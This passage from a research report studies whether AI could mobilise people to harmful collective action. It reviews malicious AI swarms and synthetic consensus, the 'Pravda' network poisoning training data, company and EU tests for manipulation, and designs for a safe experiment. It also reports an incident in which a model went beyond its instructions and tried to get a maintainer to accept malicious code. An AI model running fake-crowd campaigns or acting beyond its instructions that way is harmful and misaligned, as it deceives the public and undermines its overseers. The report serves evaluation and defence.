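All of this is mathematics and simulation, and it is hard to check because, as Granovetter concedes, thresholds are difficult to measure before people act. He describes one attempt by Dozier, who used facts about women in 23 Korean villages to estimate their thresholds for adopting family planning, and then predicted how many would adopt it. The predictions beat those of ordinary methods only when the facts explained more than about half of the variation in thresholds. Some of those facts could not have been known in advance, and adopting contraception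 is very different from rioting.

The assumption that a growing crowd attracts people is also not always true. Hong Kong students who learned that more people planned to march than they had expected became slightly less likely to go. Granovetter's simplest model cannot represent someone who joins a medium-sized crowd but avoids a large one, although he acknowledges that such people exist and would require a more complicated model.

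The Facebook voting experiment still offers the best measurement of how action spreads. For each person the notice directly brought out to vote, between four and five more voted through the influence of close friends. An evaluator could in principle multiply the formula's result by a figure like this, but this one is imprecise and applies to voting, which is safe and approved of by most people. This literature has no comparable figure for strikes or riots, where the multiplier could just as well be close to one.

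### Simulated crowds

If people decide whether to join by looking at how many others have joined, an organiser could try to fake some of those participants. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that language models make this much easier. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep the same identities and memories over time, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms at once. Older networks of fake accounts often posted the same text on a fixed schedule, which made them easier to detect.

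A swarm could create what the researchers call a synthetic consensus. Accounts that seem to belong to unconnected people, perhaps with different politics, all express the same view and like one another's posts. Real users then conclude that most people agree and adjust their opinions. Each message may be no more persuasive than an ordinary post, so an experiment on single messages would miss the effect of the apparent crowd.

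The threshold model shows how the same trick might affect action. If one convincing fake rioter were added to Granovetter's second crowd, everyone would see two rioters. The two people with a threshold of 2 would join, and soon all 100 real people would be rioting. This would be hard in a town square, where people can see who is there, but easier with a petition or an online harassment campaign, where a fake participant looks the same as a real one. Before a march, fake accounts could promise to attend, but real people might go home when they found the square empty.

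Schroeder and colleagues think swarms could tip people into antidemocratic action, and could work from the edges of social networks, where mobilisation often begins. Agents might also run thousands of small experiments an hour to learn which messages encourage or discourage voting. The researchers present such harms as "conditional claims" that may not come true. They support their argument with studies of the technology's separate parts, but report no test of whether a swarm can get people to act.

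People may also learn to distrust online crowds. Schroeder and colleagues mention two trends that could limit the harm, growing scepticism towards unverified content and a move to smaller communities. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive, which is a reason to doubt that scepticism will help much. But labels might do more against simulated crowds than against arguments, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, while a fake supporter is no evidence of support once people know he is fake.

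There is little evidence that influence operations change behaviour. During the 2016 US election campaign, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large network of fake Twitter accounts, operated by people. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found no detectable effect on users' opinions or turnout. Just 1% of users saw 70% of the content, so most of it never reached the wider public. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so the result does not prove that the operation failed entirely.

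The finding is somewhat reassuring about elections, but less so about protest or violence. A study of average effects on voters would probably not detect an operation that brought a few dozen people to a rally. AI could also remove some limits on operations that rely on human staff, such as the cost of writing posts and the time needed to test new ones. It would not automatically solve the problem of reaching people, although Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to get better at finding and joining receptive communities.

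More recent operations use AI or target it. Schroeder and colleagues report that deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed mainly at the software that collects text for training language models, so that future chatbots will repeat its claims. These cases show that people are trying to use AI for political influence, but not how many voters changed their minds or how many people took to the streets.

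To measure how a swarm affects what people do, researchers would need to know which accounts were fake, who saw their posts and what those people did next. Fake accounts are hard to identify because genuine movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, and a mistake could label real protesters as bots. Social media companies hold much of the necessary data, but they may have little reason to look for fake accounts that increase activity on their sites. Schroeder and colleagues want governments to encourage these companies to give independent researchers access to the data while protecting users' privacy.

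## What do AI companies and regulators test for now?

Google, OpenAI and xAI all check their models for abilities that would help someone build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but they treat influence over people differently. Google has set a threshold for manipulation, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, and xAI tests for manipulation with a word game. European Union law regulates some kinds of influence. Whether any of these rules cover mobilisation depends mostly on how each one defines manipulation.

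### Google's threshold

The first two versions of Google DeepMind's safety framework, published in May 2024 and February 2025, had no threshold for manipulation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced one in September 2025, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The threshold is a "critical capability level", meaning an ability that could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. Google kept it in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, but labelled it "exploratory" because research on manipulation is at an early stage.

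A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and this would reasonably result in additional harm "at severe scale". The change must occur during people's interactions with the model, which Google DeepMind (2026) described in March as "direct human-AI interactions".

Google's definition covers action because it includes the word "behavior". Read strictly, it also requires a model to change beliefs, so it would exclude a model that only prompted existing sympathisers to act. In the petition experiments, signing increased mostly among people who already agreed with the cause. Google probably doesn't intend such a strict reading, since its tests record beliefs and behaviour separately.

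The focus on direct interactions is a bigger obstacle because it leaves out people whom the model reaches indirectly. If someone talks with a chatbot and then brings three neighbours to a riot, the neighbours have not interacted with the model. Neither has a person who reads a leaflet that the model wrote.

Google's definition also sets a high threshold for harm. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. These levels cover biological, chemical and other weapons, and the risk of models escaping human control, but not manipulation. A model that could get a crowd to burn down one hostel, but could not start riots across a country, might therefore not reach any level.

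Google sets alert thresholds below each critical level, based on test results, expert judgement and other evidence, to get some warning before a model reaches that level. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google analyses it more closely and plans a response, which usually means more safeguards. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may raise the alert threshold instead. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before its public release. When judging what is acceptable, Google may consider whether other companies' models have the same ability and weaker safeguards.

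Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches the manipulation level. It reasons that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. That reasoning seems right for a gradual shift in public opinion but less so for mobilisation, since the first riot in Southport broke out the day after the knife attack.

### Google's results

According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model did not reach the manipulation level or come near the alert thresholds. In a study of 610 people in Britain, it influenced beliefs and behaviour more than written cards did on most measures. Google did not publish figures for the thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how far below them the model was.

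The study measured action by letting participants sign a petition or offer a donation, but it was far too small to detect the rare acts that make mobilisation dangerous. Only 421 participants talked with a model instructed to persuade them. If such a conversation led one person in 1,000 to do something violent, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none of the 421 did so.

Google also had outside testers send Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and extremism, and they found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. This seems to conflict with the FAR.AI test, in which Kowal and colleagues found that the same model tried to argue for most of the harmful statements when it reasoned only briefly. Both results could be right, because every statement in the FAR.AI test was so extreme that any attempt to argue for it counted as a failure, whereas many of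 the 75,000 prompts may have been easy to answer harmlessly.

The two results would be easier to reconcile if Google had published the prompts or named the testers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, called the lack of information about outside testing disappointing. He argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts of Google's account.

Google has since expanded the coverage of harmful manipulation in its safety reports. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, devotes about 14 pages to the subject, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro, and includes sections on threat models and independent testing. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has separate sections on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons, but none on manipulation.

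### Companies without a threshold

OpenAI used to track persuasion in its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside the framework. The company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The announcement does not specify which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet.

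Mobilisation to violence would easily meet some of these criteria. Riots are plausible and can be severe, and deaths are irreversible. It is more debatable whether the risk is new, since a radio station was calling for killings in Rwanda long before language models existed. The best case for leaving mobilisation out is that nobody knows how to measure a model's ability to get people to harm others. But companies have less reason to develop such a measurement if they track only the risks they can already measure.

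OpenAI could have avoided this problem by making persuasion one of the "research categories" it created in the same update. These were for abilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria, such as a model deliberately underperforming in tests. The company could then have kept working on a persuasion test without committing itself to a threshold. Google faced equally immature research five months later and added its exploratory level.

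Instead of tracking, OpenAI relies on its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. Its October 2025 usage policies also ban harassment, impersonation, the promotion of violence and "demobilization activities", such as discouraging people from voting.

Some of these rules restrict political purposes rather than harmful methods. A tenants' union that asked ChatGPT for help lobbying the council might break them, even if everything the union said was true. A request for a friendly message inviting parents to gather outside an asylum hostel might not look like campaigning.

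Even with usage rules, only a test can show how much harm a model could do for someone who got around them. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches a high level of ability in a tracked category, but no level of persuasive ability triggers that requirement.

Anthropic took a similar position in the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but thought the ability was not understood well enough to include in its commitments. Its usage policy has been less strict about politics since September 2025, allowing ordinary campaign material but banning deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters. These rules are closer to judging a campaign by its methods, though the ban on targeting could still catch an honest organiser who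 wanted to write to likely supporters.

Anthropic has continued to study influence. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86% of participants followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a part in their decision. Following advice can be sensible, so the 86% figure doesn't measure manipulation. But the low rate of acknowledgement is a good reason for evaluators to compare participants' behaviour with that of a control group, rather than ask participants whether a model influenced them.

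### xAI's word game

The manipulation section of xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) concerns models that are superhuman at manipulating people's beliefs. The company worries that someone could use such models for large-scale disinformation, or that they could damage a society's ability to work out what is true. The section does not mention getting people to act.

xAI's only persuasion test is MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI designed. One model has 15 turns to get another model to say a secret codeword without using the word. It loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for the earlier Grok 4. xAI concluded that a model that does badly at such a simple game is unlikely to pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

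This conclusion would follow only if winning at MakeMeSay were a step towards persuading people, and there is little reason to think it is. A player has to trick another model into saying a particular word, whereas an organiser openly asks people to do something. Many good union organisers would probably lose the game. It also involves no human participants, group or grievance.

Other results in the same document are more relevant. Grok 4.20 refused almost all harmful requests in ordinary chat, but had a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm, which tests models on explicitly malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment. It also cooperated with misuse more often when encouraged to by its system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever sets up the chatbot), at a rate of 32%, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. A group that built its own campaign chatbot would write those instructions.

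xAI trains Grok to refuse requests that show a clear intention to break the law. This would presumably stop a request to organise an arson attack, but not a request to invite people to a lawful gathering.

### Governments

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It covers systems that distort people's behaviour unintentionally as well as those designed to do so.

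The Act covers harm to the person whom the system manipulated, to another person or to a group, so it covers the residents of the hostel as well as the parents who receive a false story about them. A companion ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Some appeals to very poor people might fall under it, but belonging to an aggrieved religious or ethnic group is not in itself a listed vulnerability.

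The duty to find out what a model can do comes from the Act's rules on general-purpose models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", not from its ban on particular uses. Companies can show that they comply with these rules by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: cyberattacks; loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and harmful manipulation. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

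OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI therefore took on a duty to assess harmful manipulation in Europe about three months after it dropped persuasion from its own framework. The Code gives companies considerable freedom in how they do this, and a company could comply by measuring only opinions.

A framework document hosted by the research organisation METR shows what following the Code might look like. It lists the same four risks and defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to things such as public security or fundamental rights (METR, 2025). Riots in many towns could meet that definition, but a single riot might not.

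The British government does its own research through the AI Security Institute. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (December 2026), the institute's Human Influence team says its central question is what AI can get people to do, which is broader than whether AI can manipulate them. Over two years, the team has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. Its list of emerging misuse includes reports of extremist groups using AI to recruit on a larger scale.

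The institute also reports that during its own testing in the summer of 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the human maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. Google's manipulation level is for misuse, where a person with bad intentions directs the model, and was not designed for a model that tries to get someone's help without being told to.

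### True stories and violent crowds

Whether existing rules cover a campaign depends heavily on whether it uses deception. The table shows whether they would cover two of the invented campaigns from earlier, the false report about the asylum hostel and the party's open harassment of a religious minority over parking, if each ran in a hundred towns.

| Rule | False report about the hostel | Open harassment over a true complaint |
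|---|---|---|
| Google's manipulation level | Yes, if the harm is severe | Unclear |
| xAI's description of manipulation | Yes, as disinformation | Probably not |
| OpenAI's usage policies | Yes | Yes |
| EU ban on manipulation | Yes | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Possibly |

Google's position is unclear because its framework combines two ideas. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google distinguishes harm to a person's ability to reason from the harm that results, such as physical injury or damage to democracy. It says its framework focuses on the resulting harm, which would include families being driven from their homes. But the framework also requires "manipulative capabilities", and Google DeepMind's researchers define manipulation as bypassing or weakening reason. Blaming a whole minority for a parking problem might qualify, since the researchers count scapegoating as a manipulative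 tactic. A truthful appeal against the people actually responsible would be harder to include, even if it ended with a crowd burning down their houses.

Google's test is broader than its definition because it counts every signature and donation, whether the model won them with lies or good arguments. A model that was unusually good at honest mobilisation would therefore score highly, but its score would not measure whether it could direct the same people to violence.

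The EU ban is difficult to apply here because the party's supporters know who is asking, what the complaint is and what they are about to do. Their decision is cruel, but it is hard to argue that anyone prevented them from making an informed one. A prosecutor could argue that the model had inflamed their anger until they stopped thinking clearly. However, the European Commission's guidelines on the ban distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. The Code of Practice could more easily cover this case, because it lists persuasion alongside deception as a means of distorting behaviour. Whether it does would depend largely on whether "distortion" can include making people more willing to act on something true.

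Lawmakers have good reason to be cautious, because a ban on AI systems that anger people with true stories would also cover the tenants' union. European countries already have laws against harassment and incitement, which apply to the party whether or not it uses a language model. But those laws punish organisers for particular campaigns, and do not require a company to find out before releasing a model how many people the model could recruit for such a campaign.

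## How could mobilisation by grievance be tested without causing harm?

A company could learn how many people a model would recruit for an attack on a hostel only by letting it try. Akbulut and colleagues rule this out because causing real harm in an experiment on people is indefensible. Researchers can still get part of the answer from two separate tests. They can test with real participants how effectively a model mobilises people for a harmless cause. They can then test, without human participants, whether the model would try to mobilise people for a harmful one. Kowal and colleagues ran this second kind of test for FAR.AI.

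FAR.AI's test already exists, so the study below is a proposal for the missing part, an experiment with real participants.

### A study of tenants

The participants would be private tenants who already think councils should make landlords carry out repairs on time. A real tenants' organisation would run a petition asking councils to enforce the existing rules. The cause is mild and lawful, and researchers can check every claim the model makes about it. A week before the experiment, researchers would use a separate survey to identify sympathetic tenants and ask them how they feel about landlords.

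Each participant would then have a ten-minute text conversation. In the main part of the study, the model would always give the same facts about repairs and ask the person to sign. Software would switch three further appeals on or off at random. In the identity appeal, the model would talk about what tenants have in common. In the injustice appeal, it would explain why late repairs are unfair and who is responsible. In the group efficacy appeal, it would describe real cases in which tenants won repairs by acting together.

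Turning each of the three appeals on or off gives eight versions of the conversation. This is called a factorial design, and it is efficient because every participant helps to test every appeal. For example, half the participants hear the injustice appeal and half don't, and the other two appeals are equally common in both halves. The version with no appeals gives only information but includes the same request to sign. Any advantage of the other versions therefore cannot come merely from attention or from being asked, an explanation the petition experiments did not rule out.

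Two more groups would provide comparisons. One would chat with the model about something unrelated, such as recycling, to show how many people would sign anyway. The other would talk by text with experienced tenants' organisers, who would have the same facts and the same ten minutes but could make their case as they liked. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a similar group when they compared models with expert persuaders. Their software assigned each arriving participant to a model or a person while the human persuaders were logged in and waiting. Participants waited longer for a human partner, but this did not affect the models' advantage.

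The model would not be allowed to invent anything, pose as a tenant, discuss a participant's own landlord by name, or blame landlords who follow the rules. A second model would check each message before the participant saw it.

### From intention to attendance

Since people often fail to do what they intend, the study would record several acts of increasing cost.

| Outcome | What researchers would record | Cost to the participant |
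|---|---|---|
| Intention | Stated chance of acting, from 0 to 100 | None |
| Petition | A completed signature | A minute and an email address |
| Donation | Share of a £2 bonus given to the organisation | Up to £2 |
| Time | Unpaid minutes spent writing to the council about repairs | Up to 20 minutes |
| Attendance | Joining the organisation's online meeting three weeks later | An evening |

Researchers would name the petition as the main outcome in advance, because with five outcomes and ten groups, some comparisons would look impressive by chance and it would be tempting to report those. Attendance at the online meeting is the closest of the five outcomes to real mobilisation. Attendance in person would be a more demanding test, but an online meeting is more practical because the participants would live all over the country.

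After these choices, participants would answer questions to check for warning signs. They would rate their warmth and contempt for landlords who ignore repairs and for landlords in general, to show whether blame had spread to the whole group. They would also say whether they approve of breaking the rules on the tenants' behalf, from an unlawful rent strike to damaging property or threatening someone, but nobody would invite them to do any of these things. Researchers would report the average on each scale and how many people moved to its far end.

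This study could not by itself show that the model was dangerous, because the proposed definition of dangerous mobilisation requires serious harm or deception, and the study would include neither. The result would be alarming if the model brought clearly more people to the meeting than the human organisers did and also left participants at least 0.1 standard deviations more contemptuous of landlords, or more approving of threats and damage, than the organisers did. Such a result would be a reason for stronger safeguards and further tests. The 0.1 threshold is a judgement. It is two thirds of the change in support that conversations produced in the second petition experiment, so it would be a substantial side effect for a conversation about repairs.

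The human organisers are the right benchmark because they would probably make people somewhat angrier too. If the model raised attendance without raising contempt, that would only show that it is very good at organising. A rise in contempt would be worrying even if attendance stayed the same, because contempt is linked to support for violence.

### How many people the study would need

Suppose that 20% of people sign after one version of the conversation and 23% after another. A gap this small is realistic, since the eight strategies in the second petition experiment differed by 7.5 points at most. By the usual standards, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. The number of people needed in each group is then:

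n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.842 come from the 5% and 80% standards, and p₁ and p₂ are the two signing rates. The terms in square brackets measure how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. With these rates, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,940 people per group and 5,880 in total. The formula squares the difference between the rates, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

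The appeals may also work better together. For example, anger might get people to sign only if they also believe that tenants can win. If the injustice appeal raised signing by three percentage points more when the model also appealed to group efficacy than when it did not, the extra three points would be what statisticians call an interaction.

Detecting an interaction of three points takes about four times the total sample of a simple comparison, or 23,520 people. A simple comparison needs two groups, but an interaction needs four, made up of people who heard both appeals, only the first, only the second, or neither. For the same total sample, each group is half as large, which doubles the variance of its signing rate. The calculation also combines four rates instead of two, which doubles the variance again. Detecting an interaction of 1.5 points would take about 94,000 people.

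The proposed study would have 2,940 people in each of the eight versions and each of the two comparison groups, or 29,400 in total. That would be enough to detect a three-point interaction between two appeals, a three-point difference between any two groups, or an average effect of about 1.5 points for any one appeal.

Attendance is harder to study because it would be rare. If 1% of one group and 2% of another came to the meeting, the study could detect the difference, which takes about 2,300 people per group. It would probably miss a difference between 1% and 1.5%, which takes about 7,700 people per group to detect.

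The human organisers would be the main constraint. Their 2,940 conversations would take 490 hours, or about 25 hours each for 20 organisers. Some organisers are much better than others, so the results would partly depend on which 20 the researchers hired, and the comparison would be less precise than one would expect from the number of participants.

A sample of 29,400 is large, but the study of 707 political issues had nearly 77,000 participants, though it was open to any British adult. A team with less money could put 735 people in each of the eight versions, which would be enough to detect an average effect of three points for each appeal, but not whether the appeals strengthen each other. Even the full study would only measure effects on people who are paid to listen, so its results would not predict turnout for a real campaign.

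### Invented groups and expert judges

Medical researchers sometimes infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine, but they are supposed to do this only if no safer method would answer the question. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to experiments that expose people to bots or conspiracy theories. By that standard, researchers should not make thousands of tenants angry if they could learn as much from invented groups, expert judges or simulated people.

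Researchers could invent groups by randomly dividing people into teams for an online game whose rules unfairly deny one team part of its bonus. A model would then urge that team to protest together. The only outgroup would be the other team, and researchers could repay the money afterwards. They could also assign group membership at random, which is impossible with real groups such as tenants. But a team formed minutes earlier has no shared history and little pride to injure, so a weak result might only mean that participants didn't care about their team. Invented groups are best suited to testing appeals that would be too risky with real ones, such as blaming everyone on the other side.

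Another option is to have experts or a second model rate how inflammatory the model's writing is. This can show how often the model appeals to grievance but not how well those appeals work, and the experiments with Gemini showed that frequency does not always predict effectiveness. Raters are more useful for screening out false or hateful messages before participants see them.

### Simulated participants

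A language model can also simulate the participants, which would let researchers test the most dangerous appeals without upsetting anyone. But it is hard to know whether simulated people react as real ones do.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tried to reproduce earlier experiments where American Democrats and Republicans played games for money with someone whose party they knew. In one game, a player divided a sum with the other person. In another, a player sent the other person money, which was tripled on the way, and trusted them to return some. Real players favoured their own party in both games.

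For the simulation, Moon and colleagues used models that had not yet been trained to be helpful assistants, because that training makes them unrealistically nice. They gave each simulated player a long life story and matched it to a real participant. They then refined the simulation by telling the model what year it was and filtering out answers that did not fit the character. The table shows, for one of the models, how much more money players gave to their own party than to the other one.

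| Game | Real people | Simulated, without refinements | Simulated, with refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing money, 2014 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Dividing money, 2019 | 2.40 | 1.14 | 2.38 |
| Trust, 2015 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Trust, 2019 | 1.94 | 1.12 | 1.75 |

The last column is very close to the first, but the middle column shows that the result depends heavily on the method. The researchers could check each method against a known answer, which nobody testing a new appeal to grievance would have. The original results were also published years before the simulation, so the model's training data may have included them. A simulation can also match the gap while getting the amounts wrong. In the 2014 game, simulated Republicans gave Democrats 3.38 on average, while real ones gave 2.56.

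Simulation did suggest a reason the real experiments disagreed. The researchers who ran the 2019 games thought party bias had grown since the earlier studies. When Moon and colleagues varied the year and the wording of the instructions separately in simulation, the wording mattered about three times as much as the year in the game of dividing money. The 2019 instructions had ended with a reminder, in bold, of the other player's party. Researchers could use the same method to look for wording that might distort their results before they recruit any tenants.

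Moon and colleagues still regard human studies as the "gold standard". They warn that their method is less reliable for minority groups, because it has fewer suitable characters to match with real people. This is a serious weakness for research on grievance, since many aggrieved groups are minorities. The study's games also contained no persuasion, so even if simulated players behaved exactly like real ones, that would not show that simulated people respond realistically to an organiser.

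*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) simulated persuasion in an experiment that would be very hard to justify with people. One copy of a small Llama model played 3,309 characters based on respondents to an American survey. Another copy spent 30 turns trying to make one of each character's beliefs more extreme. Compared with characters in neutral conversations, the targets came to feel warmer towards people who shared the belief, relative to its opponents. They also offered more money and time to support it, and became more accepting of violent protest and more willing to go to war for it. The effects were larger for beliefs that already mattered to the character, much as real conversations got signatures mostly from existing supporters.

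The characters' resemblance to people may be superficial. The beliefs that mattered included "Retirement enhances quality of life", and those that didn't came from a list that included "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches". Few people would become more willing to go to war over either. The model was probably going along with the conversation, as language models tend to. Seckin and colleagues considered this explanation and found that related beliefs also became more extreme, while unrelated ones stayed fairly stable. This suggests that the characters were consistent, but it doesn't show that they were lifelike. Rewording the question about war also changed the results. The researchers say that AI agents are not models of humans and that the study was not meant to show how vulnerable people are.

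Results also depend heavily on the choice of model. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put five agents with fixed extreme views into a simulated population of 104 and had them discuss an election. Average opinion moved 2.8 to 2.9 points towards the extremists on a seven-point scale when GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.6-Plus played every agent, but only 0.9 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. An evaluator would have no way to tell which result is closer to how a real town would react.

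In a simulated financial crisis, one extremist had almost the same effect on opinions as ten. This may be weak evidence of the extremists' influence, because Chen and colleagues compared opinions before and after the discussion, and some of the change might have occurred with no extremists present.

Simulated people can even mislead researchers about how the model under test behaves. Given the same goal, Gemini used manipulative cues more than twice as often with simulated people as with real ones. Akbulut and colleagues think this is because simulated and real people behave differently in conversation. Simulation can therefore help researchers find faults in a study and see what a model will say, but they cannot use it to estimate how many people would act.

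### The Zurich experiment

If real participants are necessary, researchers have to decide how much to tell them. In 2025, a University of Zurich team caused a scandal by telling its participants nothing. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team ran 34 accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that language models wrote more than 1,500 comments for these accounts. The models tailored the comments to each user's gender, age, ethnicity and politics, which other models had inferred from the user's earlier posts. The researchers informed the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended.

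The moderators reported that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some identity or personal experience. These claims were false because a language model has neither.

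The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said they had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosing their use of AI would have made the study impossible. This defence is harder to accept because their instructions to the model that profiled users, printed in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, stated that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding.

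The team was right that people behave differently when they know they are talking to an AI, but researchers can hide the details of an experiment from people who have agreed to take part. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez and colleagues concealed the subject and timing of the persuasion for two months, yet every participant had agreed in advance that they might be shown persuasive information. This method gives up some realism, because volunteers may be more suspicious than ordinary Reddit users, but that seems a small loss in return for consent.

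Research without consent is not always wrong. Sen and colleagues list the conditions under which American rules allow it. The risk must be minimal, the participants' rights and welfare must not suffer, the study must be impracticable if consent is required, and researchers should tell participants about it afterwards where appropriate. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) had a better claim to meet these conditions. Its accounts gave awards to Reddit users without asking for consent, but the accounts' profiles disclosed that they gave awards, and the researchers planned to explain the study in a public post, though many of the people involved would presumably never see it. An unexpected award is close to harmless, unlike an invented story of rape. A covert appeal to a group's anger would be worse still, because it would also put the people it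 blamed at risk.

The Zurich experiment also produced little knowledge. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish. Jaidka and Ahmed could study the comments but could not tell which model or strategy had produced each one.

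The damage also went beyond the users the accounts deceived. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research said the team had failed the marginalised groups it impersonated, the forum, and other researchers who depend on public trust. It added that companies use such scandals as a reason to restrict independent research.

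### Consent and lasting anger

In the tenant study, the consent form would say that the participant might talk with an AI or a person, that their partner might urge them to take political action, and that the topic might make them angry. It would not say which appeals the researchers were comparing. Telling participants this much would not necessarily spoil the results, since voters in Lin and colleagues' election experiments knew that the model would try to persuade them, and many still changed their preferences. Participants could stop at any time and keep their payment. Software would alert the researchers to worrying messages immediately, as it did in Velez and colleagues' experiment, so that someone could step in if a tenant threatened a landlord.

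Debriefing is harder than in most persuasion experiments. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) warned participants beforehand that some information might be inaccurate. Everyone who had talked with a model arguing for a conspiracy theory then had to complete a debriefing that corrected the model's claims. The tenant study would contain no false claims to correct. A woman who learns that her landlord should have mended the boiler months ago will still have good reason to be angry after she is told that she was in an experiment.

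The debriefing could still explain to participants how the model had tried to influence them and give them practical advice about getting repairs done. To make sure participants had understood, researchers could add a short compulsory quiz, as Akbulut and colleagues did. Participants could also withdraw their signatures and donations. This would protect the political process as well as the participants, because the experiment would add nearly 6,000 names to a real campaign if a fifth of them signed. The tenants' organisation should agree to count those names separately.

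Researchers would measure anger and contempt again after three weeks and after three months, but they should check for harm sooner. Once a tenth of the participants had finished, an independent board would compare the 1,176 people who had heard the injustice appeal with the 1,176 who had talked with the model about repairs without hearing it. Groups of this size are large enough to detect a difference in contempt of about 0.12 standard deviations. The board would stop the study if the difference reached 0.2 standard deviations, or if it received a credible report that a participant had threatened someone.

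Landlords would also be at some risk, and they would not have consented. Sen and colleagues point out that medical researchers have to prevent an infection from spreading beyond the volunteers. Anger can spread similarly if a participant tells the neighbours. This is the main reason to choose a mild cause, direct the petition at councils, and keep individual landlords out of the conversation. It is also a reason not to repeat the study with ethnic or religious groups, even if the first results were reassuring.

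### What to publish

The researchers should publish their design before they begin and all the average results afterwards, including any failures. Knowing the size of each appeal's effect is unlikely to help an extremist much, since organisers have appealed to identity, injustice and hope for centuries.

It would be safer to share the tenant study's exact model instructions and most successful conversations only with researchers who agree to protect them, because someone could adapt them in an afternoon by replacing tenants and landlords with two ethnic groups. Hackenburg and colleagues made all the materials from their petition experiments public, which is reasonable when the petitions are about pigs and trees.

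Restricting access means that fewer people can check the work. It would also help an AI company that wanted to keep an embarrassing result from its critics. An independent body should therefore decide who gets access, even if the company paid for the study.
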